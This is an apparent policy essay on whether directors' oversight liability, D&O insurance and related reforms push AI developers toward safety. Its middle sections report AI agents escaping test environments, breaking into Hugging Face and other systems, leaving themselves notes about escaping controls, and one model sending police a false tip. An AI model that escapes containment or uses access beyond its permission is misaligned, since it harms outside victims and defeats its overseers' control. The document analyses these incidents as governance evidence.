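Directors have given up large sums in cases about benefits they received, rather than losses caused by poor oversight. In 2023, Tesla's directors agreed to return about $735 million in cash, stock and options to settle a claim that they had overpaid themselves.

### Whether insurers make boards more careful

Insurance does not necessarily remove all the pressure on a board. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it, much as fire insurers inspect buildings and charge less for those with sprinklers. A directors and officers (D&O) insurer could ask who tells the directors about dangerous test results, charge more if the reporting is poor, or refuse to cover a company that releases models without outside testing.

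There is some evidence that insurers can partly distinguish good boards from bad ones and set their prices accordingly. The accounting scholar John Core studied Canadian companies, which had to disclose their D&O insurance, and reported in 2000 that those with weaker governance tended to pay higher premiums.

Insurers seem to do much less about governance risk after they sell a policy. Tom Baker and the law professor Sean Griffith interviewed people across the D&O industry for *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007). They found that insurers tried to price governance risk but rarely monitored the companies they covered or gave them useful help in preventing losses. Insurers also exercised little control over the defense of lawsuits. An insurer that demanded changes could lose the customer to a less demanding rival, especially in a soft market like that of 2026.

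Insurance may lead some boards to take more risks. Chen Lin, Micah Officer and Hong Zou found in 2011 that Canadian companies with more directors' and officers' (D&O) cover made acquisitions that investors liked less. The cover may have encouraged bad deals, or boards already planning risky deals may have bought more of it. Neither explanation suggests that insurers restrained those boards.

A higher premium would also give a developer little reason to delay a valuable release. Suppose poor safety reporting raises its yearly premium from $6 million to $18 million, while a six-week delay would cost it $200 million in sales. The extra $12 million is far less than the lost sales, and the company would pay it rather than the directors.

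An insurer could influence directors more by attaching conditions to their cover than by raising the premium. If the policy covered directors only when an outside laboratory had tested each new model, skipping the test would put their own money at risk. Directors would probably insist on the test, and many would refuse to serve without cover. The insurer would need staff who can judge the quality of the test, and there have been no large AI disasters from which to estimate the risk. A blanket AI exclusion requires no such expertise, but it gives directors no reward for being careful, because it removes their cover whether or not the board tested its models thoroughly.

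## Smaller AI incidents as the likely occasions for suits

An oversight claim would be much more practical after an AI failure that costs its developer $500 million than after a disaster that does $1 trillion of harm. The developer would survive and still own the claim. Its accountants could add up the fines, settlements and lost contracts. The emails, test results and minutes would still be on file, and shareholders would have a reason to sue because their stock would still have value. Insurance might cover much of the loss.

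Whether an incident is contained depends partly on the company. Character.AI, the chatbot company in the Florida suicide case, was going through bankruptcy by October 2026, according to WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). That month, more than 20 states asked for users' private conversations to be protected in any sale of the company's assets. The states had investigated the company after a wrongful death suit, but WGMD does not attribute the bankruptcy to litigation.

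An incident can also be too small to prompt a suit, because lawyers who work for a share of the recovery will rarely spend years on a $2 million loss, however badly the directors behaved.

### Shareholder suits over AI training

In 2026, shareholders of Adobe, Microsoft and Alphabet brought derivative suits over how those companies had developed AI. The D&O Diary describes the Adobe complaint. Adobe already faced two such suits when Microsoft's shareholder sued, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New copyright shareholder derivative suit v. Microsoft, its directors & officers*. The newest is the Alphabet suit, *Rosen v. Pichai* (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*).

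| Company, filing date and federal court | Alleged warning | Alleged loss | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe, April 24, Northern District of California | Executives knew that the training data included pirated books | Copyright suits with "potential massive liability", and a fall of more than 25% in the share price | Newly filed, with a motion to dismiss expected |
| Microsoft, June 30, Western District of Washington | Copyright suits from September 2023 onward, and shareholder proposals that raised the issue | "Substantial damage", with no figure reported | Newly filed |
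| Alphabet, November 11, Northern District of California | Suits by authors, artists, musicians and voice professionals | The cost of those suits, and inflated prices paid for Alphabet's own shares | No response from Alphabet by November 29 |

The reports on Adobe and Microsoft date from soon after the filings, so a judge may have ruled on either case since.

The three suits are about copyright and what the companies told investors, not catastrophic risk. The Alphabet suit also involves biometric data. Bot Mutiny's *Rosen v. Pichai* (2026) recounts an allegation that Alphabet extracted voiceprints, which can identify a speaker, from hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings.

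The legal theory is also closer to Massey's rule against unlawful profit than to a claim that a board paid no attention. The shareholder suing Adobe's leaders accuses them of knowingly adopting an unlawful plan to use pirated books. American courts have not settled when training on copyrighted work is lawful, so directors whose lawyers thought it was probably lawful could rely on Laster's reasoning in the Walmart case. Using pirated copies is harder to defend, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over them.

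Phil Rosen, the Alphabet shareholder, says the directors knew or should have known what Google was doing. Only actual knowledge would meet the bad-faith test. Eslinger (2026) reports in *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* that Rosen also describes a "tidal wave of litigation". Copyright suits do put a board on notice that somebody thinks the company is breaking the law, but large companies face many suits that turn out to be weak.

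The Microsoft shareholder, Anderson, alleges that the board "received regular reports and approved the key decisions" on AI, according to The D&O Diary. This would help to prove what the directors knew, but it also suggests that they considered the risk and accepted it. Anderson also claims that the directors had Microsoft invest in OpenAI and supply the computing power it used for unlawful training. If a court accepted that theory, shareholders of Amazon and Google might try it over a dangerous model that those companies had financed but not built. Anderson must first overcome the problem that Washington law may not recognize oversight claims at all.

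The fall in Adobe's share price does not count as the company's own loss, though any settlements and legal fees would. Rosen makes a more inventive argument, that Alphabet overpaid for its own shares because hidden legal risks had inflated their price. Alphabet spent $169.6 billion on 1.147 billion shares between April 2023 and November 2025, an average of about $148 each. If the price had been inflated by 1%, the company would have overpaid by about $1.7 billion.

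This theory could matter for safety because a developer that bought back shares while hiding a failed test might lose money before its model hurt anyone. Proving such a loss would be hard. Authors and artists were publicly suing Google during much of the period, so investors knew about at least part of the risk. Alphabet's shares were also worth roughly twice $148 by the end of the period, which makes the purchases look like a bargain.

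All three complaints include claims under federal rules on proxy statements, the documents shareholders receive before they vote. Only federal courts can hear those claims. A federal judge would apply Delaware law to the duties of Adobe's and Alphabet's directors, but the ruling would not bind Delaware courts.

Alphabet's investors have also complained about delays. Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag* reports a proposed class action alleging that chief executive Sundar Pichai made the Gemini 3.5 Pro model seem on track when its training results were disappointing. A board that delays a model for safety reasons can avoid most of the risk of such a suit by not telling investors that the model is on track.

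### Break-ins by AI agents

The incidents closest to catastrophic risk in 2026 involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. About 700 agents took part, according to research groups cited in ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. The attack lasted around two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company.

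Other cases came to light afterward. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports an allegation that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The press did not cover the Australian case until September. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), Meta also said that its systems broke into places they should not have. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* says Google disclosed unauthorized access during a security test.

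None of the four companies appears to have published its costs from these incidents. OpenAI has certainly paid for lawyers, investigations and new safeguards. Anthropic's listing succeeded in November, a month after one of its models sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, so its costs did not worry investors much.

Regulators and nonprofits have been much quicker to act than shareholders:

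- In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, describes the letter).
- On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It wants an order keeping OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.
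- In October, the Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency reportedly plans to seek testimony from their top executives.
- Delaware's Department of Justice subpoenaed OpenAI a year after approving its restructuring, as Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported on November 2.
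- In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together under California's unfair-competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders and lists incidents at several of the companies.
- On November 16, California became the first state to sue over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. It accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance.

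As of early December 2026, no shareholder appears to have sued any of these companies' directors over the break-ins. A shareholder may have asked to inspect board records without it being publicly known, since such a demand is a private letter unless the dispute reaches a court.

It is also unclear what the directors knew beforehand. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. That allegation is about the company, so a plaintiff suing the directors would still have to show that the signs reached the board.

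### How a claim over Hugging Face would fare

Suppose an OpenAI shareholder sued the directors in December 2026 using only public information. The table shows how that suit would fare under each of the eight conditions for a successful oversight claim.

| Condition | Application to Hugging Face | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is mission critical | OpenAI depends on its models, and laws prohibit breaking into other people's computers | Good |
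| The directors failed to oversee it | OpenAI has admitted gaps in monitoring, but no public evidence ties them to the board | Poor without board records |
| Policies and committees do not prove good faith | The safety committee's best-known job is reviewing releases, and this happened in testing | Uncertain |
| The company lost money because of the failure | Investigations have cost something, but no court has imposed a penalty | Poor for now |
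| Someone can and will sue | OpenAI is private, so mainly staff, former staff and early investors could | Uncertain |
| There is something to recover | The attack has happened, but the bill is still growing | Better later |
| The company and the courts survive | Both have | Met |
| The defendants can pay | Insurance could probably cover a modest loss, depending on its exclusions | Fairly good |

OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack, whereas SolarWinds was the victim of one, so a shareholder can more easily present the danger as a matter of legal compliance. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law. OpenAI could answer that nobody there intended a break-in, which often matters in hacking cases, but California law bars the defense that the AI acted autonomously. SB 53 also helps the shareholder, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes models that evade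 their developer's control. The attack was therefore a small example of a danger that OpenAI's framework has to address, although nobody has reported harm anywhere near the law's thresholds.

California says OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models while experimenting on them. This can be reasonable, because testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if safeguards block its attempts. Directors who had approved such tests could claim the protection of the business judgment rule.

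A failure to watch the agents once those safeguards were off would be harder to defend. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important. If the researchers' advice reached the directors and they did nothing, they ignored a red flag. If a manager kept the advice from them, the shareholder would have to argue that the board had no proper system for hearing about dangerous tests. If the engineers missed the warning signs, the company may have been careless, but that is very weak evidence that the directors acted in bad faith.

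NPR also reports an allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. Such discouragement could explain why a warning never reached the board, but a shareholder would need evidence that the directors knew about the problem or had not tried to hear from staff.

OpenAI's safety committee is supposed to hear about safety evaluations before major releases, but an agent can break into a company months before anyone decides whether to release the model behind it. A shareholder could therefore argue that the board was monitoring risks at the wrong time. The directors would reply that the Preparedness Framework covers cyber risk and that the law requires only a good-faith attempt at oversight. They would probably win unless their records showed no discussion of risks during testing.

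Hugging Face worked with OpenAI after the breach and has no part in the LASST suit, according to Business Today. If it never asks for compensation, the harm to outsiders will add little to OpenAI's loss, and most of the loss would come from regulators. The size of California's penalties would depend on how a court counts violations. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, OpenAI's operating company and its foundation, each would owe $200,000. If it instead counted one misleading statement about safety for each of 10 million Californians, each would owe $25 billion. The New Mexico judgment against Meta shows that the second method is possible, although a judge could reduce such a sum drastically.

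The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A shareholder can describe all this as a possible loss, but a court might well put the shareholder's suit on hold until OpenAI's liability has been decided.

OpenAI may have lost sales when it held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September over security concerns. That loss would be hard to blame on neglect, because careful directors might have delayed the model too.

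The likeliest plaintiff may be a former employee who has kept OpenAI shares since before the attack. Some current and former staff clearly care about the subject, since California quotes them warning of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Such a plaintiff would probably benefit from waiting, because regulators can obtain emails that the 2025 inspection rules mostly keep from shareholders, and many of those emails might become public if California's case went to trial. Delaware courts usually allow about three years for claims of this kind.

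A suit filed in December 2026 would probably not survive a motion to dismiss. The shareholder would do better to ask for minutes covering the weeks before and after the attack, then wait for the state's case to produce a definite loss and more evidence.

### How the first incident becomes a red flag

Now suppose in June 2027, OpenAI's agents escape from another test because the same gap in monitoring still exists. They break into a hospital group's computers, and the damages and fines cost OpenAI $600 million. The directors could no longer say they had never heard of the danger. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on agents, more isolated test environments and quicker intervention.

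A judge could compare those promises with the directors' later conduct. Suppose the security team told the board in January that it was monitoring only half of the dangerous tests, and the minutes record no questions, no deadline and no decision to suspend the unmonitored ones. If the hospital attack followed in June, the shareholder's suit would probably go ahead, because the shareholder could show a specific warning, five months of inaction and a large loss from the problem the board had heard about.

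The result could easily be different if the directors had been trying to fix the problem. If they had received monthly figures, paid for more staff and suspended every unmonitored test they knew about, a second escape would suggest a bad outcome more than bad faith. Boeing's directors won their second case on a similar record.

OpenAI has already faced at least one repeat incident. Press Trust of India reported that an agent got past its internet restrictions during a training run on September 20, and that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other work involving its most capable models. Stopping work is much better evidence of good faith than promising to invest in safety, provided the company fixes the problem before resuming.

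An earlier incident is also a better warning when it closely resembles the later one. The Hugging Face incident was a warning to OpenAI's directors about agents escaping from tests. It gave them little evidence about whether a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen, so it would be a weak red flag in the bioweapon-warning example. It might not count as a red flag even for another escape if that escape had a new cause, such as a contractor connecting the wrong machine to the internet.

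The order in which directors hear about incidents can matter more than the order in which they happen. OpenAI's agents entered the Australian websites before they attacked Hugging Face in July, but the company appears to have identified the earlier intrusion only later. That intrusion therefore does not show that the directors ignored the lesson of Hugging Face, and they could have taken it as a warning only if someone had told them about it before the July attack.

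A board could also hear about so many incidents that none of them stood out. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI's 80 losses of control are cases the company reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. A shareholder who put all 80 into a complaint would risk repeating the mistake of the Boeing plaintiffs, who treated nearly every safety update as a red flag. The shareholder would do better to pick the two or three that involved the same gap and show when the directors learned about each.

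A public pension fund is already using Alphabet's past sanctions against its directors in a privacy suit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026), the fund alleges that the board ignored years of sanctions over products such as Google Buzz and YouTube, and that later cases about location tracking and other privacy matters cost the company more than $2 billion. A formal sanction is a clearer warning than a company's own incident report, because an outside authority has said that something was wrong. But the directors can argue that a penalty over children's videos was not a warning about location data.

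If regulators get enforceable promises from OpenAI after one AI incident, a second could expose its directors to much greater legal risk. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California already requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarizing a Politico report. California now also wants a court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. If the court ordered continuous monitoring and the directors learned that the company was not doing it, their position would resemble that of Walmart's directors after the DEA settlement.

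The Hugging Face attack is a weaker warning for other developers' boards because it is news about another company, much like the press reports that Citigroup's shareholders cited without success. But Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents in their own tests, so their directors have warnings about their own companies.

A second incident would probably cost OpenAI more than the first, even if it did the same damage. The litigation consultant Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI would find it very hard to convince a jury in the hospital's case that nobody could have foreseen an escape, and a larger verdict would give its shareholders a larger loss to recover from the directors. More shareholders might also be able to sue.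 If OpenAI had gone public by then, a pension fund that bought shares at the listing could challenge the directors' failure to act on any warning that came after its purchase.

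## What incentive is left for boards before a disaster

An oversight claim would recover very little of what a large disaster cost, but it could still make AI safer if directors took more care because they feared being sued. Whether they would depends on how much the threat matters to them when they vote on a release.

### A director's expected cost

A director loses money through an oversight claim only if several things all happen, so the expected cost is a product:

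**Expected cost = p × s × c × m × W**

Here p is the chance of a disaster, and s is the chance that both the courts and the company, or someone who takes over its claims, survive it. c is the chance that the claim then succeeds, and m is the chance that the director pays personally instead of an insurer. W is the most the director could pay.

Suppose p is 1%, s is 50%, c is 20%, m is 5% and W is $20 million. The director's expected cost is then $1,000. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, a safeguard that halved its probability would be worth $5 billion to society and $500 to the director.

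These figures are guesses, so the table changes them one at a time.

| Change to the example | Director's expected cost |
|---|---|
| None | $1,000 |
| The disaster does $10 trillion of harm | $1,000 |
| The company and the courts are certain to survive | $2,000 |
| The claim succeeds 60% of the time | $3,000 |
| The chance of disaster is 5% | $5,000 |
| The director pays personally half the time | $10,000 |
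| The defendant is a founder who could pay $1 billion | $50,000 |
| No court survives | $0 |

Doubling any input doubles the result, so the inputs with the most room to rise matter most. Making personal payment certain would multiply the figure by twenty, while making survival certain would only double it. The amount of harm does not affect the figure, as Shavell's model predicts for anyone who cannot pay for the harm.

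Under this formula, a director can also reduce the threat of liability easily. A careful discussion with good minutes might cut the chance of a successful claim from 20% to 2%, which would save the director $900. Halving the risk of a disaster would save the director only $500, and might mean arguing with the chief executive about a delay that costs $200 million.

A small threat of personal liability can still influence directors more than these figures suggest. Armour and Gordon's 2014 article about large banks, *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value*, gives two reasons. Directors cannot spread the risk of personal ruin as investors spread theirs, so they fear it more than the expected loss would justify. The company also pays most of the cost of precautions. If a director bears only 1/n of a precaution's cost, expects to pay damages of d and has a degree of risk aversion r, the threat has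 the same effect as damages of n × d × (1 + r).

An outside director who owns $1 million of stock in a developer worth $1 trillion would lose $200 if the delay cost the company $200 million. That is less than the $500 the director would save by halving the danger. A director with $5 million of stock would lose $1,000 and so would prefer to release the model. A founder who owned 2% of the company and could pay $1 billion would lose $4 million from the delay and save $25,000.

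The threat of liability might therefore influence an outside director who owns few shares and has nothing else at stake. But a board seat can pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and a director who keeps opposing releases may lose it. Armour and Gordon do not expect the factors that weaken the threat and those that strengthen it to cancel out exactly.

When the risk is a civilization-scale disaster, directors' main remaining private incentive may be fear for themselves and their families. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, according to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview with a law professor at Touro University. At that value, a 1% chance of dying in the disaster is equivalent to a $100,000 loss for a director, a hundred times the expected damages. Weil points out that people who destroy the world die too, but that they feel this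 less strongly than they would if they bore everyone else's loss.

### Discovery, testimony and lawyers' advice

Insurance does not spare directors from giving sworn testimony or having opposing lawyers read their emails. Meta's leaders settled one day into their trial, before several of them had to testify, which suggests they may have wanted to avoid testifying.

Suppose a director would pay $2 million to avoid the testimony, publicity and lost board seats, and that 30% of suits get far enough to cause them. Given the earlier chances of disaster and survival, the expected cost is $3,000, three times the expected damages. It is still small because these penalties, like damages, come only after an unlikely disaster. A disaster would damage the directors' reputations even without a shareholder's suit, but the suit could add proof of which directors had heard the warning.

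*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a presentation given in Hamburg, is optimistic about corporate law. It argues that the law on how companies make decisions already governs AI, because companies make the most important decisions about training, testing and releasing it. The duty of oversight helps by requiring "attention without specifying conclusions". The presentation also stresses that lawsuits can expose what a company would rather keep private. In the case that led to the March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube, internal documents showed employees describing addiction as a product goal.

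The prospect of exposure could lead a board to fix the problem behind a bad test result, or lead staff to stop recording such results. Under Delaware's 2025 limits on inspections, most shareholders would see internal emails only after their suit had survived a motion to dismiss.

Lawyers' advice influences boards even without a disaster. After each important ruling, law firms tell their clients what boards should do, as Debevoise did after the second Boeing case. Following the advice takes a director perhaps an afternoon, so even a tiny risk of being sued makes it worthwhile. This advice may be the oversight duty's most dependable effect, since it influences even directors who have never estimated that risk. However, boards may be able to satisfy the lawyers just by keeping a good record of their discussions.

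OpenAI's handling of one user's account shows that paying attention to a risk may not prevent harm. According to the Hamburg presentation, the company's systems flagged the account in June 2025 because its owner was planning gun violence. A safety team urged the company to tell the authorities, but the company's leaders only closed the account, because the threat did not meet their internal standard of "credible and imminent". In February 2026 the user carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. If a board had honestly discussed the warning and made the same decision, the business judgment rule would probably have protected its directors.

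### Alphabet's risk and compliance committee

A settlement can change how a board works even if no director pays anything. In December 2021, two public pension funds sued Alphabet's leaders in a California federal court. They alleged that the directors had failed to oversee, or had caused, anticompetitive practices in search, advertising technology and Android. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action* sets out what the parties agreed in 2025:

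- The board would create a Risk and Compliance Committee, with a council of managers to assist it.
- Alphabet would spend at least $500 million on compliance over up to ten years.
- The company would keep certain policies and controls for Google Chat, its internal messaging service.

The defendants, who included Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Sundar Pichai, denied any wrongdoing. Alphabet would spend the $500 million, which is its own money, on itself over ten years, at about 0.014% of its 2024 revenue each year. The plaintiffs' lawyers could ask for up to $80 million more, which insurers would pay to the extent their policies allowed.

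The funds' lawyers also received 133,000 documents (more than 1.1 million pages) that Google had already given to the Texas Attorney General. But Alphabet provided them confidentially for mediation, so they did little to expose the directors to public scrutiny.

Before giving the settlement preliminary approval in July 2025, Judge Rita Lin asked how the new committee would solve the problem alleged in the complaint. The complaint accused the board of ignoring red flags it had repeatedly received, but the settlement seemed designed to make sure the board received them. In Scott+Scott's *Plaintiffs' Response to June 18, 2025 Court Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), the funds' lawyers answered that direct and regular oversight would help the board engage with future red flags.

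That answer is weak, because directors who ignored warnings at board meetings could also ignore them in a committee. But a committee does leave a record, which could help either side in a later lawsuit.

The evidence is mixed on whether settlement reforms change companies' conduct. Safety citations at Massey kept rising after its 2008 settlement. Boeing's board gave safety far more attention after its settlement, but the company still had the door-plug accident. Neither case shows what would have happened without the reforms.

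Research on banks suggests that the committee's powers and purpose matter more than its existence. Armour and Gordon cite a study linking more active risk management to smaller losses in the financial crisis. They also cite research that found the largest losses at banks whose executives had the strongest incentives to raise the share price. They count oversight by independent directors as one of those incentives. An AI developer's committee would be more useful if it had its own experts and could stop a release than if it only received a quarterly report.

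### Whether preparing for small incidents prevents large ones

Directors face a higher expected cost from a contained incident. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of an incident that does $500 million of harm, which the company must pay for in full. The company and the courts would survive, and a claim would again have a 20% chance of success. Insurance could cover nearly all of it, so the chance that a director pays personally is only 1%. The director's expected cost is $8,000, eight times that of the $1 trillion disaster.

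| Precaution | Saving for society | Saving for the director |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of the $500 million incident | $50 million | $4,000 |
| Halve the chance of the $1 trillion disaster | $5 billion | $500 |

A director who responded only to the legal threat would concentrate on the smaller danger, even though reducing the larger one would do society a hundred times as much good. This matters less if the same precaution reduces both dangers. For example, constant monitoring of AI agents during tests could stop one from breaking into a hospital's computers, and could also prevent a much more harmful escape. Age checks might prevent lawsuits over teenage users, but they would not reduce the risk from pathogens.

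The Hamburg presentation gives some reason to worry that boards will concentrate on the wrong risks. It argues that when a jury finds a product's design unreasonably dangerous, the board can no longer treat the danger as ordinary business risk, and consumer safety becomes mission critical. This reasoning is plausible, but Delaware courts have not adopted it. The presentation concludes that an AI company's mission-critical risks "are turning out to be" the dangers to its own users, especially minors and vulnerable people. A board could monitor those dangers very carefully and still learn little about the risk from biological weapons.

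Eliminating small failures could hide a larger problem. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that liability could push companies to eliminate "warning shots" without doing much about catastrophic risk. For instance, a developer might train a model to behave well in the kinds of tests where it had misbehaved, without fixing the cause. The board would then see fewer red flags even though the danger hadn't changed.

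One way to tell whether a company's preparation is more than paperwork is to check whether it ever stops anything. The pause that OpenAI announced in September 2026 was a real and expensive response to an incident that did little known harm. But regulators and the press were also watching the company, so nobody can say how much of the pause was due to fear of an oversight claim.

### Whether corporate law can do the job

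In December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's nonprofit board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued that even creative corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks", as quoted by Board Agenda. If an AI system became uncontrollable, he argued, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down. He still saw a temporary role for good corporate governance, and thought it was most likely to succeed by making safety profitable.

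*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains why a well-meaning board might fail. "Amoral drift" is the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for companies' tendency to abandon social aims under market pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent it by limiting their shareholders' power. The chapter argues that they overlooked "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own part of the company and are hard to replace. When OpenAI's board fired Altman, its staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered them jobs. The following February, a sale of employees' shares valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

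The chapter acknowledges that its account of the episode is partly speculative. Its argument still reveals a weakness in the oversight duty. A director who blocks a release may set off resignations that ruin the company, and an expected legal cost of $1,000 does little to offset that pressure. A board that gave in after honestly discussing the danger could also say it had acted to save the business. The chapter concludes that people who believe AI seriously threatens society should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

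Tallarita has the better argument about the largest disasters, because no change to directors' duties can make a claim enforceable if no courts survive to hear it. The optimists are more persuasive about contained incidents, where boards still have something to lose and lawyers' advice can improve reporting. Regulation would also strengthen oversight claims, because directors could not defend crossing a firm legal limit as a business judgment.

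### Making directors liable for carelessness

Armour and Gordon propose stricter liability for the directors of banks whose failure could damage the whole economy. Directors would be liable for careless oversight of risk even if the bank had broken no law. Independent directors on a risk committee would review managers' most dangerous strategies. A director found careless would owe a sum based on past earnings, and insurance could not cover all of it. A shareholder could sue after a large loss that the bank survived, such as the $6 billion that JPMorgan Chase lost on its "London Whale" trades.

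As early as 1880, a New York court held bank directors to a negligence standard, partly because so many poor depositors relied on them.

Suppose a careless director of an AI developer had to repay three years of earnings at $500,000 a year, and a claim had a 50% chance of success. The director's expected cost would be $3,750 for the $1 trillion disaster and $150,000 for the $500 million incident. The rule would add a much stronger incentive to prevent incidents that the company could survive. It would help prevent the largest disasters only if the same precautions reduced both risks.

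Armour and Gordon doubt that their case fully applies to companies outside finance. A bank's collapse can spread losses through the economy that injury law seldom covers. After an oil spill, by contrast, the law already makes the company pay for some of the harm, and BP had recorded $42.7 billion in charges for the Deepwater Horizon disaster by 2013. A pathogen attack looks more like an oil spill. An AI model that thousands of businesses relied on might be closer to a bank, because its failure could cause mostly financial losses.

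The strongest objection is that companies could avoid the rule by incorporating elsewhere, and shareholders who cared only about the share price might support the move. Armour and Gordon think a federal law might therefore be necessary. But if Congress were willing to pass one, it could also set safety standards for AI directly. They reply that companies find it harder to lobby judges than regulators, so liability could back up regulations that lobbying had weakened. They say they are far more confident about the problem than about their solution.

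### Punitive damages after a near miss

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts make developers pay punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been much worse. These damages would cover the risk of harms too large for anyone to pay for afterward.

Suppose releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, the expected harm is $1 billion. If the release had a 10% chance of leading to a near miss and a judgment against the developer, that judgment would have to be $10 billion for the developer's expected cost to equal the expected harm.

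This would help an oversight claim because the developer would suffer a huge loss while the company and the courts were still functioning. A shareholder could then sue the directors for ignoring the danger, years before it killed a million people.

Weil would combine these damages with strict liability, which would make even careful companies pay. In Noema, he compares frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite. He says one advantage of liability is that the government doesn't need to know which precautions work, because companies have to find out for themselves. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, he disagrees with van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

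Current American law would make it hard to award punitive damages for the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed compensation for the actual harm. Juries would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe was. Weil thinks rough estimates would be good enough if they were not consistently too high or too low.

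The more serious problem, which Weil concedes, is that the method deters large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. An AI system that behaved perfectly until it could seize control might never produce a near miss. Weil would base damages largely on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That would discourage companies from fixing only superficial problems, but it would not help with a disaster that gave no warning.

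### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to buy liability insurance before training or releasing a dangerous model. In a talk described in Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil proposes that the required cover should increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. The developer would pay for some of the danger in advance through its premium, and victims could collect from the insurer if the company failed. As with directors' cover, the insurer could also insist on outside testing.

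The main objection is that insurers cannot cover the largest harms. Weil told AXRP that current policies cover at most around $10 billion, which is 1% of the harm in the $1 trillion disaster. If a safeguard cut the chance of that disaster from 1% to 0.5%, the fair price of $10 billion of cover would fall by $50 million. A developer would not accept a $200 million delay to save $50 million, even though the safeguard would reduce the expected harm to society by $5 billion.

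Weil would use punitive damages for whatever insurance cannot cover. He would first assume a low limit on available coverage, then raise that limit if a developer proved it could buy more. That might encourage insurers to offer larger policies, but it would not provide the money to pay for $1 trillion of harm.

The effect of compulsory insurance on directors depends on whose liability it covers. Insuring the company would protect victims and could reduce the loss claimed in an oversight suit. If the insurance covered directors instead, a settlement would be easier to collect, but they would be even less likely to pay it themselves.

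### Pay that executives can lose

A company could hold back part of its executives' pay for several years and cancel it after a serious safety failure. This would be easier than collecting from their savings, because nobody would have to prove bad faith and the company would already have the money.

Suppose an executive would lose $50 million of deferred pay in a disaster with a 1% probability. The executive's expected loss is $500,000, so halving the probability would reduce it by $250,000. That is 500 times the director's saving in the first example.

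Pay should depend on safety as well as the share price. Schwarcz argues in *Misalignment* (2015) that reforms after the financial crisis tried to align managers' interests with investors' but did not account for much of the harm to the public. The timing of pay also matters. According to research that Armour and Gordon cite, executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers took about $1 billion out of their companies in the eight years before the collapse, even after subtracting their losses on shares.

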